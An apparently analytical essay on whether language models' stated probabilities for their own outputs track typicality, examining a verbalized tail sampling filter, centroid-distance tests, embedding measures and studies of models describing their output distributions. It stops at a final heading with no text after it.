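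Because describing and sampling come apart, a stated probability can't match both a model's knowledge and its behaviour. The states provide the clearest example.

| Source of the count | California | New York | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 single answers from Claude 4 Sonnet | 95% | 0% | 4.8% |
| Complete lists of all states | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Mentions in RedPajama | 2nd most frequent | most frequent | 4th most frequent |

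If California's share of the mentions in RedPajama were 0.10, a stated probability of 0.10 would match that share but would be too low by a factor of 9.5 as an estimate of how often the model itself answers California. Such an answer would score well on Zhang and colleagues' test. A model that correctly reported how often it gives each answer, with 0.95 for California and almost nothing for New York, would have scored about as badly as the single answers did.

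The two reference sets also list New York and Texas in different orders. Rescaling the stated probabilities or moving the threshold can't fix this kind of difference.

This is also hard to reconcile with the theory that post-training only exaggerates the base model's preferences. Under that theory, New York would still be the favourite if the counts reflected the base model's answers. Either the counts are a poor guide to how a base model would answer "Name a US state", or post-training changed the order of its preferences.

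A filter whose score followed corpus frequency would have the same problem here as with the name "Elias". It would remove New York first, although almost all the repetition in Claude's single answers comes from California. That score would suit a different aim, such as removing answers that are common in human writing, whether or not the model overuses them.

How often a model gives a particular answer also depends on the prompt. Claude names California in 95% of single answers, but names every state once when it gives a complete list. Comparing stated probabilities with these frequencies therefore requires sampling with the prompt that the pipeline actually uses.

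### Answers that nobody can list

Stories and product ideas don't meet most of the conditions that made these tests possible. For example, we have no complete list of ideas for sustainable packaging, so we can't calculate a uniform baseline to compare with the stated probabilities.

Models' lists can be incomplete even when the answers can be counted. On a broader set of questions with many right answers, Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling produced about two-thirds of the right answers on average across eight models. A model that leaves out a third of the answers can still state accurate probabilities for the rest, but only if it reserves some probability for the ones it left out.

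People have also written at length about the states and the topics of the survey questions. A model can learn from its training text that New York comes up more often than South Dakota. A new product idea may not appear in that text at all. Thousands of other new ideas, some obvious and some strange, also have a frequency of zero, so frequency can't distinguish between them. Any useful score has to come from a judgement about the idea itself, such as how closely it resembles familiar products. Accurate numbers for the states are no evidence that a model can make this judgement.

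In principle, anyone can still measure how often the model produces an idea by running the packaging prompt a thousand times. But to count the smart water bottles, they first have to decide whether a variant, such as a bottle that also filters the water, is the same idea. Different rules for what counts as a repeat will give different frequencies for the same thousand outputs.

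## Do they track distance from the centre of a set of generated ideas?

Nobody can list every idea for sustainable packaging, so testing such ideas requires a measure of typicality that doesn't rely on counting. Lingo and Chhajer used centroid distance, checking whether ideas with high stated probabilities lay closer to the average embedding of everything the model had written. Theirs appears to be the only published test that compares stated probabilities for individual open-ended ideas with a separate measure of typicality.

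### The scoring question

Lingo and Chhajer call their filter verbalized tail sampling (VTS). For each idea, the model writes a name, a one-paragraph description and a category, followed by a probability from 0.0 to 1.0. The filter's threshold is 0.10, which Zhang and colleagues had already used in their example prompt for low-probability responses.

The paper contains more than one version of the question. In the main text, the model estimates how likely another language model is to produce the same concept from the same prompt, and Lingo and Chhajer repeat this version on their project page. In the appendix's prompt template, the model estimates how likely "this specific idea" is to appear among all possible responses, and it is told to give only surprising ideas, with probabilities below 0.10.

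These are different quantities. The reference set in the first version is the answers of other models, but the second version doesn't specify whose responses count. A "concept" is also broader than a "specific idea". Many models might propose packaging made from mushroom roots, but few would propose a mushroom-root wine crate with a built-in handle.

The template includes the second version only when the filter is on, and the centroid test used ideas from a run with the filter off. If that run followed the printed template, the prompt requested only "your self-assessed probability score", without specifying what the probability referred to. A model could interpret that as the chance that the idea would work.

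With the filter off, 852 of 1,000 ideas had a stated probability of 0.10 or more. In a run with the filter on, where the prompt asked for ideas below 0.10, at least 943 of 1,000 were below it. We may therefore learn little from the test about the probabilities the filter works with in practice.

### The experiment

GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, generated 1,000 packaging ideas in 200 batches of five, with a fresh conversation for each batch. The template contains instructions to write "novel" ideas and to make each one genuinely different from the others in its batch.

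Lingo and Chhajer then embedded the ideas with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a network that their filter does not use. It was trained on different data from the network they use to detect duplicates. They measured the cosine distance from each idea to the centroid of all 1,000 and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between that distance and the stated probability.

The correlation between stated probability and distance from the centroid was −0.065 (p = 0.04). As expected, ideas with higher probabilities tended to lie slightly closer to the centroid.

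They also split the ideas at the threshold of 0.10, with 148 below it and 852 at or above it, and compared the two groups' average distances from the centre. Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, was 0.056. They don't say which group was farther from the centre. The calculations below assume it was the low-probability group, as expected.

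### What the numbers mean

The table translates the results into other measures. The last three rows assume that the underlying quantities are roughly normally distributed.

| Measure | Result | No relationship | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | −0.065 | 0 | −1 |
| Variation in one ranking that the other accounts for | 0.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Pairs in which the idea with the higher probability is closer to the centroid | 52% | 50% | 100% |
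| AUC for the split at 0.10 | 0.516 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ideas below the threshold that lie in the outer half of the set | 77 of 148 | 74 of 148 | 148 of 148 |

The second row is the square of the correlation, 0.065² = 0.0042, which agrees with the R² of less than 0.005 that Lingo and Chhajer report.

For the third row, a rank correlation of size ρ corresponds to an ordinary correlation r = 2 sin(πρ/6), which is 0.068 here. The share of pairs in the right order is then

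½ + arcsin(r)/π = 0.5 + 0.068/3.14 = 0.522

The 1,000 ideas form 499,500 pairs. Ranking the ideas by stated probability would put about 261,000 pairs in the right order and 239,000 in the wrong order. Getting three in four pairs right would require a correlation of about −0.69. This calculation ignores ties, and Lingo and Chhajer don't report how many ideas shared a probability.

The AUC here is the chance that a random idea from the group below 0.10 lies farther from the centroid than a random idea from the other group. It follows from d:

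AUC = Φ(d/√2) = Φ(0.040) = 0.516

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The last row uses the same d. If a program picked 148 ideas at random, about 74 of them would lie in the outer half of the set. Picking the ideas with stated probabilities below 0.10 adds about three.

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), people rated how novel product ideas seemed compared with products they had seen. Ideas from humans averaged 40.6% and ideas from GPT-4 averaged 36.7%, a difference of about d = 0.36. That is more than six times the difference between Lingo and Chhajer's two groups, though the two studies used different measures.

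### How much weight the p-value can bear

A p-value of 0.04 means that if probability and distance were unrelated, 4% of such experiments would still produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.065. The p-value depends on the number of ideas as well as the strength of the relationship. With 1,000 ideas, any correlation beyond about ±0.062 gives a p-value below 0.05. With 100 ideas, a correlation of −0.065 would have a p-value of about 0.5, and with 10,000 ideas, even −0.02 would be significant.

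A confidence interval is more useful here. For a correlation this close to zero, the 95% interval is approximately

−0.065 ± 1.96/√(1,000 − 3) = −0.065 ± 0.062

or −0.13 to −0.003. At the weak end, the stated probabilities contain almost no information about distance. At the strong end, they account for 1.6% of the variation in rank and put 54 pairs in 100 in the right order. So whether or not the result counts as significant, a strong relationship between these scores and this yardstick is very unlikely.

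The 95% interval for d between the two groups is wide, from about −0.12 to 0.23, because only 148 ideas were below the threshold. This corresponds to an AUC between 0.47 and 0.56, so the experiment doesn't establish that the ideas the filter would keep are any farther from the centroid than the rest.

These calculations treat the 1,000 ideas as independent, which they are not. The model writes the fifth idea in a batch after the other four and their probabilities. If a batch starts with an unusual idea and a low probability, the later ideas may also be unusual and get low probabilities. Five correlated ideas carry less information than five from separate conversations.

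The effect on the p-value depends on how much stated probability and distance vary from batch to batch. Let a be the share of the variation in stated probability that lies between batches, and b the same share for distance. With five ideas per batch, the variance of the correlation grows by a factor of about 1 + 4ab. If a and b are both 0.16, the factor is 1.10 and the p-value rises to 0.05. If both are 0.3, the p-value is about 0.08.

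Lingo and Chhajer don't report either share. The instruction to make the ideas in a batch different could keep b small. But the same concept can recur in separate batches, as expected from a model with mode collapse, and each repeat counts as a new observation, so the reported p-value is probably too low.

Standard methods can handle such data. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* used a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between raters and between ideas separately, because each person rated many ideas and each idea had many raters. The same approach would work for ideas within batches. Researchers could also recalculate the correlation on many random selections of whole batches. Lingo and Chhajer state that their code and data are public, so others could run these analyses without generating anything new.

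### One set of ideas

The result comes from one domain, one generator and one embedding model. Lingo and Chhajer also ran the unfiltered prompt for exam questions and creative writing prompts, and twice more for packaging, but they report the correlation for only one set of 1,000 ideas. They don't report it for Claude Haiku 4.5, the other model they tested, or for the embeddings that their pipeline uses.

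The additional packaging runs would be a useful check, because the p-value is so close to the usual cutoff of 0.05. Even if the true correlation were −0.065, a new run of 1,000 independent ideas would give a p-value below that cutoff only about half the time. The result might be clearer for exam questions, which were far more repetitive than packaging ideas, so the contrast between common and rare outputs may be larger.

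### The claim of a reliable order

When they introduce the filter, Lingo and Chhajer write that the probabilities provide "a reliable relative ordering between obvious and non-obvious candidates". Their own test doesn't support this, since the order is right for only 52 pairs in 100, which is hardly better than chance. They acknowledge that the signal is "weak in absolute terms". They treat the test as a secondary check and base their case for the filter mainly on the small overlap between what it rejects and what duplicate removal rejects.

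They add that the filter's value doesn't come from "fine-grained probability calibration". But the weak result is a rank correlation, which measures ordering rather than calibration, and ordering is the one property the filter needs.

The probabilities are also badly calibrated if they mean what the main text says. Another model answering the same prompt writes five ideas, so the probabilities of all distinct concepts can add up to at most five. The stated probabilities of the 852 ideas at or above 0.10 add up to at least 85, and Lingo and Chhajer found that nearly all of those ideas were distinct when they checked for duplicates. Unless "the same concept" is defined very loosely, the stated probabilities are more than ten times too high on average.

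A correlation across all 1,000 ideas could hide an ability to tell the extremes apart, such as the smart water bottle at 0.45 and the decomposing container at 0.03, if the model ordered the ideas in between almost at random. The split at 0.10 gives no sign of this ability. If the relationship were equally strong across the whole range, a correlation of −0.065 would imply a d of about 0.12 for groups of this size. The actual d was half that, although chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Comparing the highest-scored ideas with the lowest-scored ones would test for the ability directly, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

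Lingo and Chhajer also cite Zhang and colleagues for the finding that models' self-assessments preserve order even though they are poorly calibrated. The closest evidence in Zhang and colleagues' paper is the result for US states, which is a poor guide to packaging ideas. The experiments with poems, stories and jokes didn't test the order of individual responses.

Lingo and Chhajer warn that systematic biases in the model's self-assessment could affect which ideas survive, and that similar embeddings don't always mean similar ideas. The second problem could also explain the weak correlation, since centroid distance may be a poor measure of typicality. If so, the stated probabilities could be better than the test suggests, but the test would provide no evidence that they are.

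### No replication so far

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication with another model or in another domain. The nearest recent work compares the distributions that models report with the distributions of their repeated answers, as in the experiments with states and surveys.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), stated distributions covered 34 or 35 travel destinations, while 300 requests for a single destination produced answers concentrated on very few. *CogGym* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model than those in the earlier experiments, on predicting how people's answers vary in studies of human cognition. In the text-based studies, the median divergence from people's answers was 0.11 when the model stated a distribution and 0.29 when the researchers built one from ten repeated runs.

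Both results fit the earlier finding that models describe distributions better than they sample from them. But both results concern sets of short answers, where one whole distribution can be compared with another. A filter for packaging ideas has to rank individual paragraphs of free text, and the correlation of −0.065 is still the only direct measurement for that task.

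## Is distance from a centroid a good measure of typicality?

How much the correlation of −0.065 counts against the stated probabilities depends on how well centroid distance measures typicality.

### Where the measure comes from

Using distance from a centroid to measure typicality resembles an old theory of how people form categories. In 1975, Rosch had 209 English speakers rate 565 items, from 1 to 7, as examples of ten categories such as birds, tools and furniture. They rated chairs as more typical furniture than clocks. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) explain in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* that typicality also affects behaviour. For example, people are quicker to confirm that an item belongs to a category if it is a typical member.

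*Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, 2025) summarizes prototype theory as the view that people represent each category by a prototype, the average of its members, and compare new items with it. On this view, a penguin is an atypical bird because it is large and can't fly, unlike the average bird.

Centroid distance uses an average of embeddings in place of the mental average. This makes sense for birds, most of which resemble one another. But a set of 1,000 packaging ideas may not have a single centre, and the embeddings also reflect features unrelated to the idea, such as the length and style of its description.

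### When the average falls between groups

Suppose a set has 50 items at −1 on a number line, 50 at +1 and one at 0. The centroid is 0, so the item at 0 has a distance of 0 and every other item has a distance of 1. By this measure, the only item without a copy is the most typical. A score that correctly gave the 100 common items the same high probability and the item at 0 a low one would have a correlation of +1 with distance, although a good score is supposed to have a correlation of −1.

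The 50 items on the left could be packaging made from mushrooms, the 50 on the right could be packaging made from seaweed, and the oddity could be a box made from both.

Cosine distance has the same problem. If every embedding eᵢ has length 1 and c is the centroid of n embeddings, then

cos(eᵢ, c) = (1/‖c‖) × (1/n) Σⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Because the centroid's length, ‖c‖, is the same for every idea, ranking ideas by centroid distance is the same as ranking them by their average similarity to the whole set. An idea that is moderately similar to everything can therefore rank as more typical than one that the model keeps repeating. Suppose 50 arrows point 60 degrees to the left, 50 point 60 degrees to the right and one points straight ahead. The lone arrow has an average similarity of about 0.50, while each of the others has about 0.25, even though it has 49 exact copies.

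The measure works better when one idea dominates. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. The centroid of such a set should lie near the river metaphors. Packaging ideas may be more scattered. When Lingo and Chhajer ran their unfiltered prompt with three random seeds, a clustering program found 2, 14 and 17 groups.

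### Uneven embedding spaces

Embeddings are spread unevenly across directions, which researchers call anisotropy. In *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?*, Aguilar Martín (2026) embedded descriptions of tens of thousands of video games from the online store Steam. The median cosine similarity between two games was 0.41, whereas random directions in the same space have similarities close to 0. Some embeddings also have "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates that dominate the similarity between texts.

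A shared prompt makes texts even more similar. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median cosine similarity of about 0.11 between answers to different prompts, and of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from topic, format and length. Cosine similarity only modestly predicted whether two answers expressed the same idea.

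A common remedy for anisotropy is to subtract the average embedding from each text's embedding. In Aguilar Martín's data, this and related corrections brought the median similarity close to 0. But subtracting the average moves the centroid to the origin, where it has no direction, so cosine distance from it is undefined.

Distance from a centroid also depends on the embedding network. In *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space*, Toro-Hernández, Vieira Filho and Cabral-Carvalho (2026) analysed lists that people had produced in four experiments, such as the properties of a duck or as many animals as they could name in a minute. They calculated five measures with three embedding networks. Centroid distance agreed least across networks, while measures of the step from one item to the next agreed well.

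They attribute the disagreement to anisotropy and rogue dimensions, which give each network its own centroid. That explanation is uncertain, because a transformation that evens out the space made little difference to their comparisons between groups of people. Each of their centroids also came from one person's answers about one concept, often only about five items, and a centroid of 1,000 ideas should be more stable. Still, the disagreement suggests that Lingo and Chhajer might have got a different correlation with another network. Their duplicate counts did change with the network. Using the same ideas and similarity threshold, one network classed 4.0% of the late ideas as near-duplicates of early ones, and the other classed 0.8%.

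### What distances on a map predict

In a study published in November 2026, Aguilar Martín tested whether distances between existing works can guide the search for new ones. Aguilar Martín built separate maps of Steam games, computer science papers and US patent applications from items dated before a cutoff, then compared each map with the items that appeared later.

One of the scores, meant to find empty regions of the map, mostly reflected how close a region was to the average of the whole collection (correlation 0.74 to 0.80) and how many items it held. To test the scores against a known answer, Aguilar Martín created artificial holes by deleting groups of neighbouring items. This score detected the holes at best slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.45 to 0.59, while three scores that measured local density reached 0.74 to 0.99.

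Even the valid density scores didn't predict which regions would grow fastest. Their AUCs ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, compared with 0.73 to 0.92 for a simple measure of how much of a region's content was recent. Distance from the nearest existing item was slightly better at telling new papers from old ones, with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.64, but was close to chance for patents, at about 0.51. New items weren't consistently farther from the collection's centroid.

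Distance was weakly and inconsistently related to quality. Among 6,697 new games, those farther from any earlier game had slightly better reviews (correlation 0.11 to 0.13), but patent offices were slightly less likely to grant applications far from earlier ones (−0.08). None of these tests had people rate how ordinary an item seemed, so they don't establish whether distance measures typicality. They do show that a large distance isn't enough to conclude that an item is original or good.

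### Five alternatives

| Measure | What it captures | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour density | how close the most similar ideas are | one embedding per idea | length and style affect the embeddings |
| Cluster size over repeated samples | how often the model gives the idea | thousands of samples and a rule for grouping them | the rule changes the counts |
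| Likelihood per token under a base model | how predictable the wording is | an open base model | rewording an idea changes its score |
| Agreement among other models | how often other models give the idea | the same prompt run on many models | the choice of models affects the result |
| Human typicality ratings | how ordinary people find the idea | several raters per idea | groups of people disagree |

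**Nearest-neighbour density** solves the problem of the two groups. Each of the 100 common items has 49 neighbours at a distance of 0, while the oddity's nearest neighbour is 1 away. The measure takes little compute, but it still depends on embeddings. In a pilot for the One-Word Census, Parikh used embeddings to find models with unusual answers, and Baidu's Ernie 4.5 stood out most because of its long answers and unusual formatting. When limited to one word, Ernie was more conventional than most models.

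Lingo and Chhajer's data allow a rough test of whether stated probabilities track local density. If they did, near-duplicates of earlier ideas should have high stated probabilities. Of the 852 ideas with a stated probability of 0.10 or more, 26 were near-duplicates (3.1%), compared with 4 of the 148 ideas below 0.10 (2.7%). With only 30 near-duplicates, the test could easily miss a real difference, but it gives no sign that a better distance measure would show stated probabilities tracking typicality.

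**Cluster size** directly measures how often a model produces an idea. Sampling cost about $0.50 per 1,000 ideas in Lingo and Chhajer's experiments, but deciding which samples express the same idea is hard. Schaeffer and colleagues applied three clustering methods to 2,150 metaphors for time from 43 models. One method produced more than 40 groups, another produced 5, and the third produced 4.

They also had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each metaphor and record what it compared time to, without using embeddings. It found a river in 90.2% of the texts. A separate instance of the model, which hadn't seen the labels, agreed about the river in 98 of 100 randomly chosen texts. The full list had 144 different comparisons, but 66 of them appeared only in one model's brainstormed lists. Rare ideas are therefore harder to count than the most common one. An idea with a true frequency of 1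 in 1,000 also has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 independent samples. This seriously limits tests of a filter meant to find rare ideas.

Likelihood under a base model has a longer history as a measure of typicality. Misra and colleagues took sentences such as "A robin is a bird" and measured the probability that various language models assigned to the last word. Across Rosch's items, these probabilities correlated with human typicality ratings at 0.24 to 0.41. A simple program that counted sequences of up to five words did about as well as some of the smaller neural networks.

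*Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 50 variants of each network, made by randomly switching off some of its units. It found that results from single networks had overstated the relationship. It also found no correlation between an item's typicality and its frequency in the training text of BERT, one of the networks.

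Both experiments kept the predicted word the same within each category, so that a name such as "ostrich" wouldn't lower the score just by being rare. This isn't possible for a paragraph about packaging, because its likelihood depends on every word in it. Base models are more useful for short answers. Parikh gave several of them about six popular answers per category, and they ranked the most popular one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance.

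**Agreement among other models** most closely matches the filter's question, which in its main version is about another model's output. The direct test is to give other models the same prompt and count how often they produce the same concept.

The One-Word Census shows how such a count works. Parikh collected the 105 models' answers between July and early October 2026 and matched them by exact wording, so the method needs neither embeddings nor a judge. An answer's surprisal is

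s(a) = −log₂((count(a) + 1) / (N + V))

where count(a) is the number of times other models gave the answer, N is the number of answers they gave in total and V is the number of different answers. Adding 1 keeps the result finite for an answer that no other model gave. Ignoring that correction, "carrot" has a surprisal of about 0.1 bits as a vegetable and "potato" about 7.7. The counts were also stable. For the models that Parikh tested again after about three months, the most popular answer changed in only 2 of 31 categories.

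Small changes to a prompt can matter more. Models answered "diamond" 30% of the time when asked for a gemstone and 88% of the time when asked for a precious stone. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan". Durian is therefore the most typical answer to that prompt, though it is rare when models are simply asked for a fruit. The packaging prompt asks for "novel" ideas, so a fair test has to prompt the other models for novel ideas too.

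Exact matching won't work for paragraphs. The labels that Schaeffer and colleagues used would be a substitute, but a language model's output would then determine which ideas count as the same.

Human ratings are the right measure if the aim is to find ideas that people consider unusual, but one has to specify which people. Gupta and colleagues compared how often speakers of five languages named members of eight categories. The average correlation between two languages ranged from 0.25 to 0.71. Human answers are also becoming harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a small pilot with crowdworkers because they suspected that language models had written most of the responses.

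*Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* compares 100 people's first associations with 100 samples from each of three models. The answers that models repeated tended to be common among people too, but people's answers varied more. For "beach", 47% of people answered "sand", while Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, gave that answer in every sample. People gave an average of 38 different responses to each word, and Qwen gave 1.4. Parikh found a similar pattern when comparing models' answers with older surveys of US students. When asked for a tree, 31% of the students named "oak" first, while "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers. "Orange" was the first fruit for 14% of the students but made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers. An orange would therefore be fairly typical judged by the students' answers but very rare judged by the models'.

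Research on human ratings also provides the best reason to suspect that the problem is with centroid distance and not with the model's stated probabilities. In *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4*, Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate how typical book descriptions were of their genres and how typical politicians' tweets were of their parties. Its ratings matched human ones at least as well as the best earlier method, which required training on hundreds of thousands of texts. At least one model can therefore judge the typicality of whole texts. However, the questions named a category, and GPT-4 hadn't just written the texts it rated. Several other models matched human judgements only moderately at best.

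### How much can noise explain?

Random error in either measure weakens a correlation. The standard correction is

true r = observed r / √(reliability of score × reliability of yardstick)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that isn't random error. It can be estimated by measuring the same items twice and correlating the results. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Nobody has published either reliability for the packaging ideas, but the formula shows how low they would have to be. The table ignores the minus sign.

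| Reliability of both measures | Corrected correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.065 | 52% |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 73% |

If half the variation in each measure were noise, correcting for it would raise the correlation only to 0.13. The corrected correlation would be high enough to get about three in four pairs right only if each measure were about 90% noise.

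This correction is too generous for judging a filter. A filter uses a single stated probability for each idea, so noise in that number affects which ideas it discards. The correction should therefore cover only the noise in the typicality measure. If that measure has a reliability of 0.5, the correlation becomes 0.065/√0.5 = 0.09.

The formula also doesn't correct for a measure that captures the wrong thing. Suppose centroid distance had a correlation of only −0.2 with true typicality. Then even a score that matched true typicality perfectly would have a correlation of only −0.2 with centroid distance, and −0.065 would be about a third of that. Repeating the measurement wouldn't reveal the problem, because a network normally gives the same text the same embedding each time. In the example with 101 items, the distances contain no noise, so the correction would leave the correlation at +1,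 even though distance ranks the items exactly backwards.

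## Can a model know its own output distribution?

The weak correlation for packaging ideas may be partly due to flaws in centroid distance as a measure. But there is also reason to expect a model to be bad at stating how often it would generate a given long text, because it never calculates that frequency while writing.

### One idea in many wordings

The own-sampling frequency of an idea is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it:

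F(idea | prompt) = Σ P(text | prompt)

*Beyond Tokens* (2026) calls this sum the "semantic probability". Suppose a description of a packaging idea has 30 places where either of two words would do. The idea then has at least 2³⁰ wordings, or about a billion. A model that writes the description calculates token probabilities along only one of them, which gives one term of the sum.

Running the prompt 1,000 times and counting how often the idea appears estimates the total probability of all its wordings without listing them. A model can't do that in a single pass of generation, so a probability it states in one pass has to come from an estimate it learned in training.

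Recalling how common something is in the world is easier, because a model can learn it from its training text. But Claude 4 Sonnet's habit of answering "California" results from its own training, so the text it learned from probably contained little about that habit, although newer models' training text may include descriptions of older models' habits.

A network may nevertheless contain some information about its own distribution. *Beyond Tokens* examined a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token, and found that they cluster by semantic probability. A small predictor could therefore estimate this probability from the hidden states without sampling. *ShED-HD* (2025) describes a related method by Kossen and colleagues, in which a classifier uses the hidden states of a single answer to predict whether repeated answers would agree or differ. Researchers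 trained both tools on examples whose distributions they had already measured. The model writes its stated probability without these tools, and the information in its hidden states may not affect the number it writes.

### Describing the spread of answers

*SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) tested whether models can summarize their own answer distribution in words. A good summary lists all the answers the model would give if asked many times and how likely each one is.

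To score a summary, the researchers sampled 50 answers to the same question from the model. They took another sampled answer and hid one word. A second model, the judge, predicted the word twice, once from the 50 answers and once from the summary alone. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the two predictions should match. Suppose the question is "Who was Australia's first prime minister?" and the hidden word is a surname. A judge that gives "Barton" a probability of 0.78 after reading the answers should give it about 0.78 after reading the summary. The score is the average distance between the two predictions, so lower is better.

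The metric ranked a complete summary above one that left out some possibilities or details in 93% of pairs. It also agreed with the majority of human raters almost as well as individual raters agreed with one another (0.69 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Kirchhof and colleagues then tested 20 open models on 3,000 factual questions. Their baseline was the model's most likely answer, with no mention of alternatives. The table shows distances, multiplied by 1,000, for five of the models.

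| Model | Single answer | Summary | Summary after step-by-step reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Summaries that a model wrote without seeing any samples scored at most 2 points above the single-answer baseline, and often below it. The baseline is hard to beat because Qwen2.5 72B always gave the same answer to half of the questions, and a single answer is the best possible summary for those. But a model with access to its own distribution could identify those questions.

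Qwen2.5 72B's reasoned summaries mostly did not reflect its own output distribution. They listed several answers for 67% of the questions on which its sampled answers agreed, and for 85% of those on which they differed. These rates correspond to a correlation of only about 0.2 between whether a summary listed several answers and whether the sampled answers differed.

Training didn't fix the problem. Kirchhof and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 faithful summaries, and its scores improved on the training questions but not on new ones. The models could describe their output distributions when the researchers sampled 10 or 20 answers, put them back into the prompt and asked for a summary. On one part of the data, these summaries scored 88, where lower is better, and people who summarized the samples by hand scored 90.

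The test is harder than filtering in one respect, because writing a summary requires the model to come up with alternatives and weigh them, while filtering only requires it to give a number for an existing text. A model that fails this test could therefore still rank its ideas usefully. The questions were also factual and the answers mostly short. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that a model can look up how often it would say something.

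Putting samples into the prompt would help a filter mainly with common ideas. In 20 samples, an idea with a frequency of 0.10 has an 88% chance of appearing at least once, while an idea with a frequency of 0.001 has a 2% chance. The five ideas in a verbalized sampling batch can't replace these samples, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context.

### Reasoning before the number

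Reasoning could work as a kind of sampling that takes less compute, since a model that reasons at length often considers several answers before it settles on one. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this with the reasoning model DeepSeek R1-32B on 270 questions about facts and mathematics. Their results concern confidence that an answer is correct, so they apply to typicality only by analogy.

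One experiment compared two explanations of where stated confidence comes from. The model might read it from some internal state, in which case reasoning should add little, or it might have no such source and need to explore possible answers first. The experiment varied the amount of exploration by cutting the reasoning off at a fixed number of tokens, or by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop.

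Without reasoning, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. The AUC rose to 0.72 with 200 tokens of reasoning and to 0.88 with much longer reasoning. Sampling ten answers without reasoning, grouping them by meaning and measuring their spread also gave an AUC of 0.88, and used about 218 tokens per question.

Longer reasoning also leads to better answers, which could explain part of the gain. The factual questions are more informative because accuracy on them hardly changed, rising from 51% to 53% with 200 tokens of reasoning, while the AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. A separate model that saw only the reasoning could also reconstruct similar confidence scores. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to draw on. Their data don't support a claim that strong, because the AUC without any reasoning was 0.66,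 well above chance. But most of the useful information seems to come from the alternatives in the reasoning.

Kirchhof and colleagues tested the same DeepSeek model and found that reasoning made its summaries worse, with a distance of 108 compared with 96 for the single answer. The results are compatible because reasoning that switches between Cambridge and London is a good sign that the answer may be wrong, even if the model would never have answered "London". An estimate of how often the model would give each answer must include the answers it really produces, in the right proportions, and reasoning doesn't reliably supply them.

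### The token probability of a fixed text

Researchers who can read a model's token probabilities might compare the stated number with those instead of sampling thousands of texts. But a text's token probabilities depend on the prompt before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang measured how much they change for answers to factual questions, using five open models and four datasets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read the token probabilities. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

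The token score averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer and had also requested a confidence score.

The order of the answers changed too. The token score predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. Stated confidence did not change, so its AUC was 0.702 in both cases, which made it the better predictor after the bare question but the worse one after the original prompt. This reversal was too large to attribute to chance in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. Telling the model to give only a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to remove the advantage of stated confidence.

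The same problem arises with typicality. Even if researchers use the pipeline's own prompt, the probability of the fourth idea in a batch depends on the first three ideas and the numbers beside them. It measures how likely the idea was as the fourth entry in that list, which may be very different from how often the idea appears across 1,000 batches. Reported agreement or disagreement between stated and token probabilities means little unless researchers specify where they read the token probabilities.

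Sampling avoids this choice, but whether sampled probabilities are better than stated ones depends on what they are supposed to predict. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) had pairs of model instances solve mazes, with each instance seeing only half of the map. The instances took turns sending each other probabilities for the next move. In one version the model wrote the probabilities, and in another the researchers sampled ten responses and sent the share that chose each move.

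With GPT-4.1-mini, the pairs solved more mazes when they exchanged sampled probabilities. With the newer GPT-5.4-nano, exchanging them made little difference. Shi and colleagues attribute this to calibration. When GPT-5.4-nano's ten responses didn't all agree, the most popular move was right much less often than its share of the responses implied. The researchers suggest that post-training may have made the model's choices too uniform.

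In the mazes, the stated probabilities and the sampled shares were both judged against the correct move, which they only estimate. The sampled share is also a direct measurement, with some random error, of how often the model samples each move. GPT-5.4-nano could therefore state probabilities that are as useful as its samples for solving mazes but wrong about its own behaviour.

### Models that predict their own outputs

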